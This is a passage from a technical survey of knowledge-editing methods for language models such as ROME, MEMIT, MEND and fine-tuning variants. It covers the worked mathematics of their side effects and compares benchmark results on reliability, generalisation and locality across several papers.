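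*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) uses the outer product in an editing method called MEND. MEND trains small auxiliary networks that take $k$ and $e$ and return a new pair of vectors, whose outer product becomes the weight change. For a matrix with 10,000 rows and columns, such a network takes in 20,000 numbers instead of 100 million. Training favours the new answer on a related prompt and penalises KL divergence on a randomly chosen one. MEND learns from example edits how to adjust the input direction, which ROME computes from a formula. *HiEdit* (2026) still uses the outer-product decomposition to make long sequences of edits.

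### A worked example with two old keys

In this example, a layer has two inputs and one output. Its old keys are $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and their outputs should stay the same. The new key is $(1, 1)$, and its output should rise by 1.

Idealised gradient descent minimises $\tfrac12(\Delta k - 1)^2$ in small steps from $\Delta = 0$. Every gradient is a multiple of the new key, so the change always has the form $(c, c)$. It adds $2c$ to the new key's output, and training stops at $c = 0.5$.

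For ROME and MEMIT, the two old keys give $C_0$ the diagonal entries 9 and 1, so $C_0^{-1}k = (1/9,\,1)$ and $q = 10/9$. ROME divides $C_0^{-1}k$ by $q$, and MEMIT divides it by $1 + q$.

| | Gradient descent | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight change | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.053, 0.474) |
| Change for the new key (wanted: 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.53 |
| Change for old key (3, 0) (wanted: 0) | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.16 |
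| Change for old key (0, 1) (wanted: 0) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.47 |
| Sum of squared unwanted changes | 2.5 | 0.9 | 0.25 |

Gradient descent changes the output for $(3, 0)$ by more than it changes the output it was meant to edit. ROME avoids most of this by putting nine tenths of the change into the second weight, where the old keys have smaller components, but its error for $(0, 1)$ is 0.9 instead of 0.5. A covariance-weighted edit has a smaller total error, but it can be worse for a particular old key, especially one that points in a direction few others share.

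MEMIT's total is low partly because its edit is weaker. If gradient descent stopped at the same 0.53, its squared unwanted changes would sum to 0.69. At equal strength, ROME and MEMIT cause the same squared error, and gradient descent causes 2.8 times as much. This ratio depends on how uneven the old keys are. If they were equally strong in every direction, $C_0$ would be a multiple of the identity matrix, and gradient descent would find ROME's solution.

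The gap comes from the loss, not from gradient descent itself. If the loss also included the squared changes for the two old keys, gradient descent would converge to MEMIT's weights exactly. The closest practical equivalent is to keep training on the original data alongside the new fact. Mitchell and colleagues report that this improves locality over training on the edit alone, but that the edits still generalise poorly. Unlike MEMIT, this approach also requires the training data at the time of each edit.

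### Where real training departs from the example

The fine-tuning baseline in the ROME paper trains one layer with Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, and stops early. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's size. On the first step, every weight with a nonzero gradient therefore moves by about the learning rate, however small its gradient. For a gradient $ek^{\top}$ this first step is

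$$\Delta \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(e)\,\mathrm{sign}(k)^{\top},$$

so the effect on another key depends on $\mathrm{sign}(k)\cdot k'$. Small entries of the key count as much as large ones. In the example this makes no difference, because both entries of the new key are 1. With a new key of $(1, 0.1)$, plain gradient descent would change the first weight ten times as much as the second, and Adam's first step would change both equally.

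Real runs also take many steps. Jeong and colleagues train one matrix on 3,000 requests in batches of 100, for 25 passes and 750 updates in total. The error vectors change after each update because the model's predictions have changed. If only one matrix is trainable, the keys for a given text stay fixed, because no earlier weights change. When several layers are trainable, a change in a lower layer alters the keys that enter the layers above, so the outputs of those layers can change for old facts even where their own weights stay the same.

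The example is therefore a good guide to the direction of a small gradient step in one layer, but not to the damage from a complete fine-tuning run. It also uses squared error on a layer's output, whereas the training loss for language models is normally based on the probability of the next token.

### What cross-entropy does to the other answers

The standard loss for fine-tuning is cross-entropy, the negative log of the target token's probability. For target $y$ and logits $z$, it is

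$$\ell = -\ln p_y = -z_y + \ln\sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

Its derivative with respect to each logit is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_i} = p_i - \mathbf{1}[i = y],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[i=y]$ is 1 for the target and 0 for every other token. The gradient is thus the current distribution minus a "one-hot" distribution that puts all probability on the target.

For the Louvre prompt, the probabilities of Paris, London and Rome are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the gradient with respect to their logits is 0.7, 0.2 and −0.9. If the logits could move freely, one step of size 1 against the gradient would lower Paris's logit by 0.7 and London's by 0.2, and raise Rome's by 0.9. The table compares the result with longer training and with the ideal edit, which moves only Rome's logit.

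| | Rome | Paris | London | KL divergence, non-target tokens (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0 |
| One step of length 1 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Four steps of length 1 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| One step of length 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Ideal edit | 0.80 | 0.156 | 0.044 | 0 |

London's probability rises in the first step even though its logit falls. Paris loses so much that the sum in the softmax denominator shrinks by 24 percent, and London's own term shrinks by only 18 percent. For a small step, the log probability of any non-target token $i$ changes by

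$$\eta\Big(\sum_j p_j^2 - p_y - p_i\Big).$$

A non-target token therefore gains probability if it starts below $\sum_j p_j^2 - p_y$, which is 0.44 here. If there were a fourth word with almost no probability, its probability would rise by 32 percent in the same step, compared with 8 percent for London. This is typical of fact editing, where the old answer often has most of the probability and the new one very little.

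As training continues, Rome's probability rises and London's eventually falls along with Paris's, but by then the ratio of Paris to London has dropped from 3.5 to 1.4. Cross-entropy lowers the logits of likely wrong answers faster than those of unlikely ones, so it flattens the non-target distribution when the logits can move freely. The amount of flattening depends on the path. One long step and four short ones both bring Rome to 0.80, but the long step produces twice the non-target divergence.

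Reweighting examples does not remove the problem. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) describes each loss by the distribution it pulls the model towards. Standard cross-entropy pulls towards the one-hot target. A loss weighted by the target's current probability pulls towards a mixture of that target and the model's own distribution. For the Louvre prompt, the mixture is Paris 0.63, London 0.18 and Rome 0.19. Although this mixture keeps the ratio of Paris to London, the gradient is the ordinary one multiplied by 0.1, so small steps would follow the same path more slowly and the ratio would change just as much by the time Rome reached 0.80. The KLOD loss instead adds a penalty on changes to the non-target distribution.

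The search for a target vector in ROME and MEMIT minimises the same negative log probability as fine-tuning, so the gradient at the logits is initially the same. Nothing in the search preserves the ratios between the probabilities of the other answers on the edited prompt.

### How training on one prompt changes another

In a real network, the logits can't move freely, because every prompt uses the same weights. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe how a gradient step on one prompt $x_u$ changes the predictions on another, $x_o$. For a single output token and a small step,

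$$\Delta \ln p(\cdot \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\,A(x_o)\,K(x_o, x_u)\,G(x_u).$$

The rightmost factor, $G$, is the gradient of the loss with respect to the trained prompt's logits, which for cross-entropy is the current distribution minus the one-hot target. The matrix $K$ turns this into a change in the other prompt's logits. It is the product of the two prompts' logit gradients with respect to the weights, so it measures how similar the prompts are under the model's current weights. $A$ converts the change in logits into a change in log probabilities by subtracting the average change, weighted by the model's current probabilities.

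If training updates only one matrix and each prompt has one relevant key, $K$ takes a simple form:

$$K(x_o, x_u) = (k_o\cdot k_u)\,J_oJ_u^{\top}.$$

Here $J$ describes how each logit responds to the layer's output. The change in probabilities depends partly on the dot product from the two-key example and partly on the later layers. Even prompts with similar keys have little influence on each other if the later layers use the edited output in unrelated ways.

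Suppose $K$ passes on half of each logit change from the Louvre prompt to "The Eiffel Tower is in". If the model starts with Paris at 0.90, London at 0.06 and Rome at 0.04, one step on the Louvre fact changes these probabilities to 0.84, 0.07 and 0.08. Rome's probability has doubled, although Paris is still the top answer.

Ren and Sutherland first illustrated the idea with handwritten digits. Training a network on images of a 4 also raises its confidence in "4" for images of a 9, because the two look alike. They then fine-tuned language models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preferred answers from each of two dialogue datasets. Every 25 updates, they measured the log probability of several kinds of response to 500 of the training questions.

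- The answer used for training became more likely throughout.
- Paraphrases of it, and the less preferred answers to the same questions, became slightly more likely at first and then less likely.
- Random word sequences, and the correct answer with its words shuffled, became less likely from the start.
- The correct answer to a different training question became more likely throughout, even though the model had never seen it paired with this question.

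The researchers attribute these patterns to two pressures. Training on an answer also raises the probability of similar answers, while the requirement that probabilities sum to one pushes every other answer down. As the model learns the answer, the gradient shrinks and the downward pressure outweighs the upward one. An early rise doesn't prove similarity, since London also rises and then falls in the softmax example, where the words have no similarity. The contrast with random text is better evidence, although the researchers assumed without measuring that random text has low similarity.

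The last pattern matters most for editing many facts together, because it suggests that the new answer to one request can become more likely on another request's prompt just because both were in the training set. Ren and Sutherland propose that this explains some hallucinations after fine-tuning. Their test used long dialogue answers, so it doesn't measure how large the effect is for one-word facts. The theory also assumes that the relative influence of one prompt on others stays fairly stable during training. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a study of models that refuse harmless requests, applies the same formula only to the first output token, where it holds without the complications of longer sequences. The first token is also the one that most edits of single facts need to change.

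### The squeezing effect

Some training methods also lower the probability of an unwanted answer. An editor might, for example, train against "Paris" as well as for "Rome". Gradient descent then takes a step in the opposite direction on the unwanted token, and the lost probability doesn't spread evenly over the alternatives. For one step of length 1, the three-word example gives:

| | Paris | London | Rome |
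|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| After a step against Rome | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| After a step against Paris | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.13 |

Training against "Rome" also lowers the probability of "London", and the probability both lose goes to "Paris". Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove that when only a model's final layer is updated, the token trained against always becomes less likely and the most likely of the other tokens always becomes more likely. If one token already has nearly all the probability, all the others become less likely. The effect is stronger when the token trained against was unlikely to begin with.

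The step against Paris leaves Rome at only 0.13, because three quarters of the lost probability goes to London. Lowering the probability of the old answer therefore does little to raise that of the new one.

Squeezing occurs because the reversed gradient lowers one token's logit and raises the others in proportion to their probabilities, so the largest of them rises most. *SPS* (2026), which applies the idea to reinforcement learning, starts its derivation by lowering a single logit. That change can't produce squeezing if the other logits stay fixed, because the probabilities of all the other tokens then grow by the same factor.

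Ren and Sutherland observed squeezing in Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour one response over another. Over eight epochs, the log probability of the model's top choice at each position, summed over a response, rose from −113 to −63. The probabilities of the other responses they tracked fell, eventually including those of the preferred responses. Plain fine-tuning on a new fact has no reversed gradient, so it does not squeeze the non-target distribution. In the softmax example, it flattens that distribution instead.

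### Why low rank and small weight changes are not enough

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) limits the form of the update. It freezes $W$ and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows, the change has rank at most $r$. The second MLP matrix in GPT-2 XL has 1,600 rows and 6,400 columns, or about 10.2 million weights, while a rank-8 LoRA update to it has 64,000 weights. *HyperEdit* (2025), a system for editing text according to instructions, generates LoRA matrices for selected layers of a frozen model. *Edit at your own risk* (2023) describes a closely related method, direct low-rank editing, which trains a product of two thin matrices in one layer.

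Low rank does not make an update selective. All three solutions in the two-key example have rank one, yet at equal strength gradient descent causes 2.8 times as much squared error as ROME. The first LoRA step also resembles an ordinary gradient step. Training usually starts with $B$ at zero and random values in $A$, so the first step changes only $B$. Its effect on another key is

$$\Delta k' = -\eta\,e\,(Ak\cdot Ak').$$

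This is the same error vector as before, multiplied by the dot product of the two keys after a random projection. Averaged over random choices of $A$, that dot product is proportional to the dot product of the original keys. Later steps can adjust $A$, but the loss only trains $A$ to avoid old keys if the training data include them.

A limit on the size of the update has a similar weakness. The constrained fine-tuning baseline in the ROME paper caps how far any single weight can move. With a cap of 0.5 in the two-key example, the only change that completes the edit is gradient descent's solution, $(0.5, 0.5)$. The cap excludes ROME's solution, $(0.1, 0.9)$, which does less damage overall. A limit on the total length of the weight change can also exclude ROME's solution, which has length 0.91, while allowing gradient descent's, which has length 0.71. Such limits bound the output change for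 a key of a given length, but a bound loose enough to allow the edit can also allow large errors elsewhere. Mitchell and colleagues note that fine-tuning on a single example tends to overfit even with a limit on the distance between the old and new weights.

Training only one matrix doesn't control the distribution either. Jeong and colleagues report a test that used ordinary cross-entropy to train a single MLP matrix of Llama 3 8B on 3,000 CounterFact edits. On unrelated prompts, the next-token distributions at the answer positions averaged 10.1 nats from the originals, so tokens drawn from the original model's distribution had become about 25,000 times less likely, by geometric mean.

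## Benchmark experiments: MEMIT against fine-tuning on the same facts

MEMIT beat fine-tuning by a wide margin in the first large comparison of the two, in 2022. Since 2024, several groups have run similar comparisons with better fine-tuning recipes, and fine-tuning has matched or beaten MEMIT on most of the scores they report. The better recipes explain much of this reversal, and the choice of which side effects to measure explains part of the rest.

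### The 2022 test with 10,000 facts

Meng and colleagues made 10,000 zsRE edits to GPT-J with MEMIT and three other methods. Their fine-tuning baseline, FT-W, uses weight decay, which penalizes large weights. The scores are percentages.

| | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited GPT-J | 26.4 | 25.8 | 27.0 |
| MEMIT | 96.7 | 89.7 | 26.6 |
| FT-W | 69.6 | 64.8 | 24.1 |
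| ROME, one edit at a time | 21.0 | 19.6 | 0.9 |
| MEND | 19.4 | 18.6 | 22.4 |

FT-W scored 27 points lower than MEMIT on reliability but only 2.5 points lower on locality. MEMIT did better on this dataset mainly because fine-tuning failed to teach the model many of the facts. The unedited model answered only 27 percent of the unrelated questions correctly, so side effects could not lower that accuracy by much.

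On 10,000 CounterFact edits, FT-W made the new answer more probable than the old one for 99.4 percent of requests, slightly more than MEMIT's 98.9 percent. But FT-W reduced locality from 83.5 to 46.9 percent, while MEMIT reduced it to 73.7 percent. FT-W also cut the fluency of the model's free writing from 622 to 294, while MEMIT left it almost unchanged at 620. Meng and colleagues measure fluency by the entropy of two- and three-word sequences, which drops when a model repeats itself.

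Meng and colleagues repeated the CounterFact test with 17 different numbers of edits, from 1 to 10,000. ROME did well up to 10 edits and deteriorated from 32. MEND began to decline at 6 edits, and at 10,000 it barely changed the model, so its locality was high, at 83 percent. MEMIT scored best on large sets of edits. The fine-tuning curve is harder to interpret because the right amount of weight decay depends strongly on the number of edits, and they tuned it only for 10,000. The same problem affects their comparison of 27 relations at 300 edits each, where MEMIT beat fine-tuning on every relation.

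Fine-tuning did have one clear advantage in this test. It took 29 minutes for 10,000 edits, and MEMIT took 7.4 hours.

### Three baselines and their handicaps

FT-W trains only layer 21 of GPT-J, for at most 25 steps. In *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, Gangadhar and Stratos (2024) used plain fine-tuning on the same layer with 10,000 zsRE facts and reached 99.9 percent reliability and 87.4 percent generalisation. FT-W's low reliability on zsRE therefore doesn't reflect a limit of that layer. Locality with plain fine-tuning was 20.5 percent, somewhat below FT-W's.

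FT-L, the constrained baseline from the ROME paper, limits how far any single weight can move. In the single-edit CounterFact results that Gangadhar and Stratos list for GPT-2 XL, this limit raised locality from 40.4 to 70.3 percent but cut generalisation from 87.9 to 48.7 percent, so the edits often worked only for the original wording. ROME scored 75.4 percent on locality and 96.4 percent on generalisation.

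Later versions of FT-L have a second handicap in their loss function. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (2024) describes the loss as raising the probability of all the answer's tokens in one prediction. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, describe it as training only on the answer's last token. Under either description, the model is never trained to produce the answer one token after another. When Yang and colleagues tested FT-L on Llama 3 8B, its reliability was zero on both zsRE and CounterFact. Most CounterFact answers are a single token, but the researchers append an end-of-text marker to every answer, so even a single-token answer becomes two tokens long. This may be why FT-L failed on CounterFact too.

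FT-M corrects the loss by applying cross-entropy to every token of the answer and none of the prompt, so the model isn't trained to predict the question. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) credits this change to Damien de Mijolla. Later experiments traced FT-M's handicap to its training schedule.

### Adding prefixes and true facts to the training data

Gangadhar and Stratos started with plain fine-tuning on the full sentence of each fact and made three changes. They restricted the loss to the answer. For each edit they added 15 copies with random text in front, much as MEMIT does when searching for target vectors. They also added 20 true facts per edit that the model should keep, such as "Crate & Barrel was founded in Chicago". This gave 360,000 training examples for 10,000 edits. The table shows the results on CounterFact with GPT-J, next to those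 from the MEMIT paper.

| | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 622 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 620 |
| FT-W | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 294 |
| Plain fine-tuning (LoRA) | 79.6 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 626 |
| + loss on the answer only | 97.1 | 62.1 | 34.7 | 564 |
| + random prefixes | 100.0 | 92.5 | 38.0 | 551 |
| + true facts | 98.8 | 93.6 | 72.0 | 352 |
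| All three changes, layers 3–5, no LoRA | 98.8 | 96.8 | 80.2 | not reported |

The prefixes account for most of the gain in generalisation, and the true facts account for nearly all the gain in locality. The locality result fits the two-key example, where fine-tuning damages old outputs less when the loss includes them. Training only layers 3 to 5, a subset of the layers that MEMIT edits, produced better generalisation and locality than MEMIT.

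The locality gain may apply mainly to prompts like those in CounterFact. Gangadhar and Stratos removed any added fact that appeared in the evaluation, but the rest still came from CounterFact's training split and had the same form as the neighbourhood prompts used to test locality. MEMIT instead protects keys from ordinary Wikipedia text. The fine-tuned model's free text also got much worse, with fluency falling to 352.

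Adding a language-modelling loss on Wikipedia text, with a weight of 0.1, partly repaired this. Fluency recovered to 609, and the combined score fell only from 86.5 to 84.8, compared with 85.8 for MEMIT. But MEMIT still did better on consistency, which measures how similar a model's free text about an edited subject is to a reference text. MEMIT raised consistency from 29.4 to 40.1, while fine-tuning with the added loss left it at 29.2. The new facts therefore seem to have influenced free text more after MEMIT, even though fine-tuning did as well on short prompts.

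Adding DPO to train against the old answer lowered the combined score from 86.5 to 85.5. For single edits in GPT-2 XL, the researchers' best fine-tuning recipe scored 83.1 on CounterFact, below ROME's 89.2, so fine-tuning wasn't better in every setting.

### Editing with whole paragraphs

When the target answer is short, the loss is computed on only a few tokens. In *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?*, Xiong, Tan and Chen (2025) instead edited models to answer a question with a whole paragraph. Earlier papers had reported that fine-tuning failed badly at this. Xiong and colleagues varied the loss, the layers, the matrices and the chat template (the standard formatting around a user's message).

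The loss made the largest difference. When they trained the second MLP matrix of one layer in Llama 3 8B with the single-prediction loss, the model's answers had a word overlap of 12 out of 100 with the target paragraphs. With the loss on all answer tokens, the overlap was almost 100. This version, FT-UKE, also beat the specialised methods on rephrased questions:

| Word overlap, Llama 3 8B, one edit at a time | Edited question | Rephrased question | Unrelated text, against the unedited model |
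|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 15.7 | 5.5 | 100 |
| MEMIT | 31.4 | 15.9 | 55.7 |
| AnyEdit, made for long text | 100.0 | 43.3 | 43.3 |
| FT-UKE | 100.0 | 65.5 | 48.5 |

MEMIT's higher locality is less impressive because most of its edits failed, and a weak edit changes less. AnyEdit is a fairer comparison for FT-UKE, the fine-tuning method, which beat it on both generalisation and locality. When the researchers trained on up to 100 edits together, fine-tuning's average lead over the specialised methods grew from 6.8 to 10.8 points.

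A single edit considerably changed every model's answers to unrelated prompts. Much of this may be rewording, since a similarity score based on meaning stayed near 80 for both MEMIT and FT-UKE. One different word early in an answer can also change everything after it.

Accuracy on a small set of multiple-choice questions from MMLU fell by only 0.08 points for MEMIT and 0.35 points for FT-UKE. A model's open answers can therefore change a lot with almost no drop in its score on a general exam.

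### Training on one request at a time, or on all of them

Yang and colleagues found that existing code for fine-tuning as an editing method trained the model on one request until it had learned it, then moved on to the next and never returned to earlier ones. They call this depth-first training. Ordinary fine-tuning is epoch-based, meaning it passes through the whole set several times and makes a small change for each example or group of examples.

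A layer with one output shows why this matters. Suppose request A has the key (1, 0) and should raise the output by 1, while request B has the key (0.6, 0.8) and should lower it by 1. Training on A gives the weight change (1, 0). Training on B until its output is right then makes the total weight change (0.04, −1.28), which reduces the change in A's output from 1 to 0.04. Depth-first training stops there. If training keeps alternating between A and B, the change in A's output is 0.65 after the second pass, 0.88 after the third and 0.96 after the fourth, and B's output is correct at the end of each pass.

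Yang and colleagues tested the schedules on 1,000 edits, keeping the batch size at 1 so that only the order of training changed. With FT-M on Llama 3 8B, epoch-based training raised reliability on zsRE from 75.3 to 99.7 percent and generalisation from 67.2 to 91.8 percent. On CounterFact, reliability rose from 80.0 to 99.9 percent.

The researchers divided the zsRE requests into five groups of 200 to see which edits had been lost. At the end of the depth-first run, the model still reproduced 96 percent of the last group but only 51 percent of the first. After five epochs of ordinary training, it reproduced at least 97 percent of every group. FT-L did not improve on zsRE with the new schedule, which suggests that its loss had a different cause.

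The schedule fixed the forgetting of earlier edits but did not restore the models' general capability. When Llama 3 8B was edited with zsRE facts, the schedule raised its average score on five general tests from 28.3 to 39.3 percent, still far below the unedited model's 57.3 percent. Mistral 7B's average fell slightly, from 18.1 to 15.6 percent.

Larger batches improved capability substantially and reduced generalisation a little. Yang and colleagues attribute this to averaging, which smooths out the noisy gradients of single examples. The smaller number of updates may also contribute. With 1,000 requests, an epoch takes 1,000 updates at a batch size of 1 and 10 at a batch size of 100. With an optimiser like Adam, fewer updates can leave the weights closer to their original values.

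### A search over 160 places to fine-tune

FT-M had taken its choice of layer from the locate-then-edit methods, so Yang and colleagues searched for a better location. They trained five parts of each layer separately: the entire layer, its attention, its MLP, and each of the two main MLP matrices. For the 32 layers of Llama 3 8B, this took 160 runs, each on the same number of zsRE edits. They did the same for Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

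Fine-tuning could learn the edits at almost every location. Training early layers, around 3 to 8, gave the highest generalisation, with a smaller second peak around layers 20 to 25. Capability survived best in later layers and when only one MLP matrix was trained. The locations were chosen mainly for capability, on the reasoning that extra training data could improve generalisation afterwards. They were the second MLP matrix of layer 22 for Llama 3 8B, all of layer 23 for Mistral, and the second MLP matrix of layer 6 for Qwen.

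The resulting method, LocFT-BF, combines the epoch-based schedule, larger batches and the chosen location. The table gives its results for 3,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, which had to generate its answers without teacher forcing.

| | zsRE: reliability | zsRE: generalisation | zsRE: capability | CounterFact: reliability | CounterFact: generalisation | CounterFact: capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
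| MEMIT | 26.2 | 23.3 | 25.7 | 71.9 | 48.5 | 19.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5 | 40.6 | 54.7 | 94.3 | 39.9 | 54.1 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.0 | 75.8 | 57.0 | 99.7 | 33.2 | 57.1 |
| LocFT-BF with prefixes | – | – | – | 99.6 | 50.9 | 57.0 |

LocFT-BF was the most reliable method in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets, beating the runner-up by an average of 34 points. On Llama 3 8B, it took 0.27 seconds per zsRE edit, while MEMIT took 9.9 seconds. Its one weak result in these tests was generalisation on CounterFact, where the rephrased prompts begin with irrelevant text. That result improved when the researchers added five random prefixes per edit. MEMIT and AlphaEdit already train with random prefixes.

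Part of this lead comes from LocFT-BF training on all 3,000 requests in every epoch. Yang and colleagues ran the other methods in a sequential setting, where an editor can't return to an earlier batch and locate-then-edit methods sometimes collapse. This setting also differs from the MEMIT paper's single batch of 10,000 edits. The researchers argue that fine-tuning can handle a stream of edits by adding each new request to the stored set and training again. That is practical when training takes so little compute, but it doesn't test how well one update survives the next.

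Yang and colleagues also tuned LocFT-BF more than the competing methods. They used zsRE edits to choose its location for each model, but kept the other methods' official settings except for batch size. AlphaEdit's reliability on zsRE was 64.5 percent on Llama but about 3 percent on the other two models. Yang and colleagues see this as a sign that AlphaEdit is unstable, but poorly suited settings could produce the same pattern.

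### Up to 100,000 edits and 72 billion parameters

Yang and colleagues then increased the number of zsRE edits to 100,000 on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They compared LocFT-BF with RLEdit and UltraEdit, two recent methods that had mostly kept capability intact at 3,000 edits. Capability fell sharply under both above 20,000 edits. LocFT-BF kept reliability close to perfect and capability near its original level, although generalisation declined.

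On Qwen2.5 72B, 100,000 edits reached 99.8 percent reliability and 57.6 percent generalisation, while capability fell from 64.8 to 62.5 percent. The researchers lacked the resources to search again for the best location in a model this large. In their tests on larger models, they reused the location found in the 7B model, matching either its layer number or its relative depth, and both worked.

Restricting training to one location mattered more on some models than on others. Fine-tuning all the weights of Llama 3 8B on 3,000 zsRE edits improved generalisation to 87.6 percent but reduced capability to 40.4 percent. On Qwen, the same training gave 84.7 percent generalisation and left capability at 59.1 percent, slightly above the unedited model's 58.5. Yang and colleagues call full fine-tuning too destructive to be practical, but their Qwen results on zsRE don't support this.

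None of these runs has a locality score because Yang and colleagues measured capability instead, which they consider a more direct and rigorous test of unintended damage. Their capability average covers the same five tests as the KLOD paper's, none of which includes questions about subjects similar to the edited ones. Jeong and colleagues later measured LocFT-BF's locality and found that it fell on CounterFact.

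### Constrained fine-tuning in a masked diffusion model

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, adapted MEMIT to masked diffusion models and found that it outperformed constrained fine-tuning on LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model of this kind. A masked diffusion model starts with an answer made entirely of blanks and fills them in over several steps, using the text on both sides, rather than generating text from left to right. Park and Jo tried several strengths of the fine-tuning constraint and reported the best.

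After 500 CounterFact edits, fine-tuning scored 99 percent on reliability but 28 percent on generalisation, while MEMIT scored 91 and 56 percent. Park and Jo then improved MEMIT by including half-filled answers in the search for target vectors, because the model produces these as it writes an answer of several tokens. Their version scored 95 and 64 percent.

The measured side effects of the two methods were similar. The average over six general tests was 76.3 percent before fine-tuning and 76.2 percent after it, and MEMIT also stayed close to the original. Locality was 22 percent for fine-tuning and 18 to 19 percent for the two versions of MEMIT. These figures are low because the model had to generate the correct answer about the neighbouring subject, which the unedited model did in only about 18 percent of cases. Neither method made the model noticeably worse at recalling the neighbouring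 facts. On a second dataset, with two-token answers, fine-tuning had better locality than MEMIT, 18 against 12 percent, but again generalised worse.

Park and Jo conclude that targeted editing generalises a fact to paraphrases much better than constrained fine-tuning does. The result is clear for the baseline they tested, but it doesn't establish the same for fine-tuning in general, because LocFT-BF also generalised poorly on CounterFact, at 33 percent on Llama 3 8B, until Yang and colleagues added prefixes. Prefixes might have narrowed the gap in LLaDA as well.

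### Why the verdicts differ

The reliability results are the easiest to reconcile. Fine-tuning failed to store facts when its loss covered only part of the answer, when it never revisited earlier requests, or when its settings limited its learning. Without these problems, it reached about 99 percent reliability on both short answers and paragraphs, in models from several families. The low scores for FT-W on zsRE and FT-L on Llama therefore reflect how those versions were trained rather than a general limit of fine-tuning.

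Generalisation depends more on the training data and the constraint. A model fine-tuned on only one wording of a request tends to learn that exact wording, and a tight limit on weight changes makes this worse. MEMIT's standard procedure already includes varied contexts, so comparing it with fine-tuning on one bare prompt per fact tests the effect of those contexts as well as the method. When the fine-tuning data also included prefixes, fine-tuning generalised about as well as MEMIT or better on GPT-J, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen.

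The evidence on side effects is harder to combine because the studies used different measures. Meng and colleagues found that FT-W damaged both neighbouring facts and free text. Gangadhar and Stratos preserved neighbouring facts by training on similar ones, but the first version of their method still damaged free text. Yang and colleagues preserved general test scores but didn't measure neighbouring facts. There is therefore strong evidence that fine-tuning can store facts and preserve broad skills, but much weaker evidence that it can do so without changing related facts.

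### What answer-matching scores can show

All these locality scores check particular answers. If the model passes a CounterFact neighbourhood prompt before an edit and fails it afterwards, that is good evidence of a side effect, because the edit's new answer has become more likely than the correct one. The large gap between FT-W and MEMIT on this test is evidence of this kind. A pass is weaker evidence that there was no side effect, because a prompt still passes if the edit reduces the correct answer, Ankara, from 60 to 5 percent and raises the new answer, Glasgow, from 1 to 4 percent.

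On zsRE, the combined score can count a change in behaviour on unrelated prompts as improved locality. The score is the harmonic mean of reliability, generalisation and locality, so an editor with perfect reliability and generalisation that leaves GPT-J's locality at 27.0 percent can score at most 52.6. MEMIT's 50.8 is close to that maximum. Gangadhar and Stratos exceeded it with 62.0 because their fine-tuning raised locality to 35.6 percent. Restricting the loss to the answer had already raised locality to 32.9 percent, before they added any true facts. The model had probably become better at answering questions in the zsRE format, which may be welcome but still changes its behaviour on unrelated prompts.

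The CounterFact results on GPT-J show most clearly what these scores don't measure. MEMIT and the LoRA fine-tuning run with all three changes had almost the same locality, 73.7 and 72.0 percent, and their reliability differed by only 0.1 points. But the fluency score for free text was 620 after MEMIT and 352 after fine-tuning. The two updates had very different effects on the probabilities of words that the test questions didn't cover.

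## Comparing whole distributions before and after an edit

*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, a January 2026 paper, reports the usual locality scores alongside direct comparisons of the model's output distributions before and after editing. In its test of 2,000 CounterFact edits made to Llama 3 8B with MEMIT, the usual score fell only from 89.3 to 87.7 percent, but the most likely next token changed on 23 percent of the prompts where the output should have stayed the same.

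### What the usual scores compare

Most papers score locality in one of these ways:

- Old against new, the CounterFact score: the original answer must stay more probable than the edit's new answer. *HiEdit* still used this test in April 2026.
- Exact match: a prompt passes only if the model generates the dataset's reference answer word for word.
- Token match: the score is the share of the reference answer's tokens that are the model's top choice under teacher forcing. This is the usual score for zsRE.

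All of them check the edited model against an answer in the dataset, and none uses the model's probabilities from before the edit. They can therefore miss shifts in probability that matter to anyone who samples text from the model or relies on its confidence. *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models* (Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues, 2025) compares token probabilities with task accuracy before and after editing, and reports that edited models can become less confident than their accuracy warrants.

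### CounterFact+: stating the edit before the test prompt

The choice of test prompts can also hide side effects. Ordinary neighbourhood prompts never mention the edited subject, so in 2023 Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues built CounterFact+, which puts a sentence stating the edit before each prompt. If the edit changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, one test prompt becomes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is", and the right answer is still French. The table gives the neighbourhood score after single edits, meaning the fraction of prompts that pass the old-against-new test.

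| | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact+ | GPT-J, CounterFact | GPT-J, CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| FT-L | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| ROME | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.79 | 0.33 |
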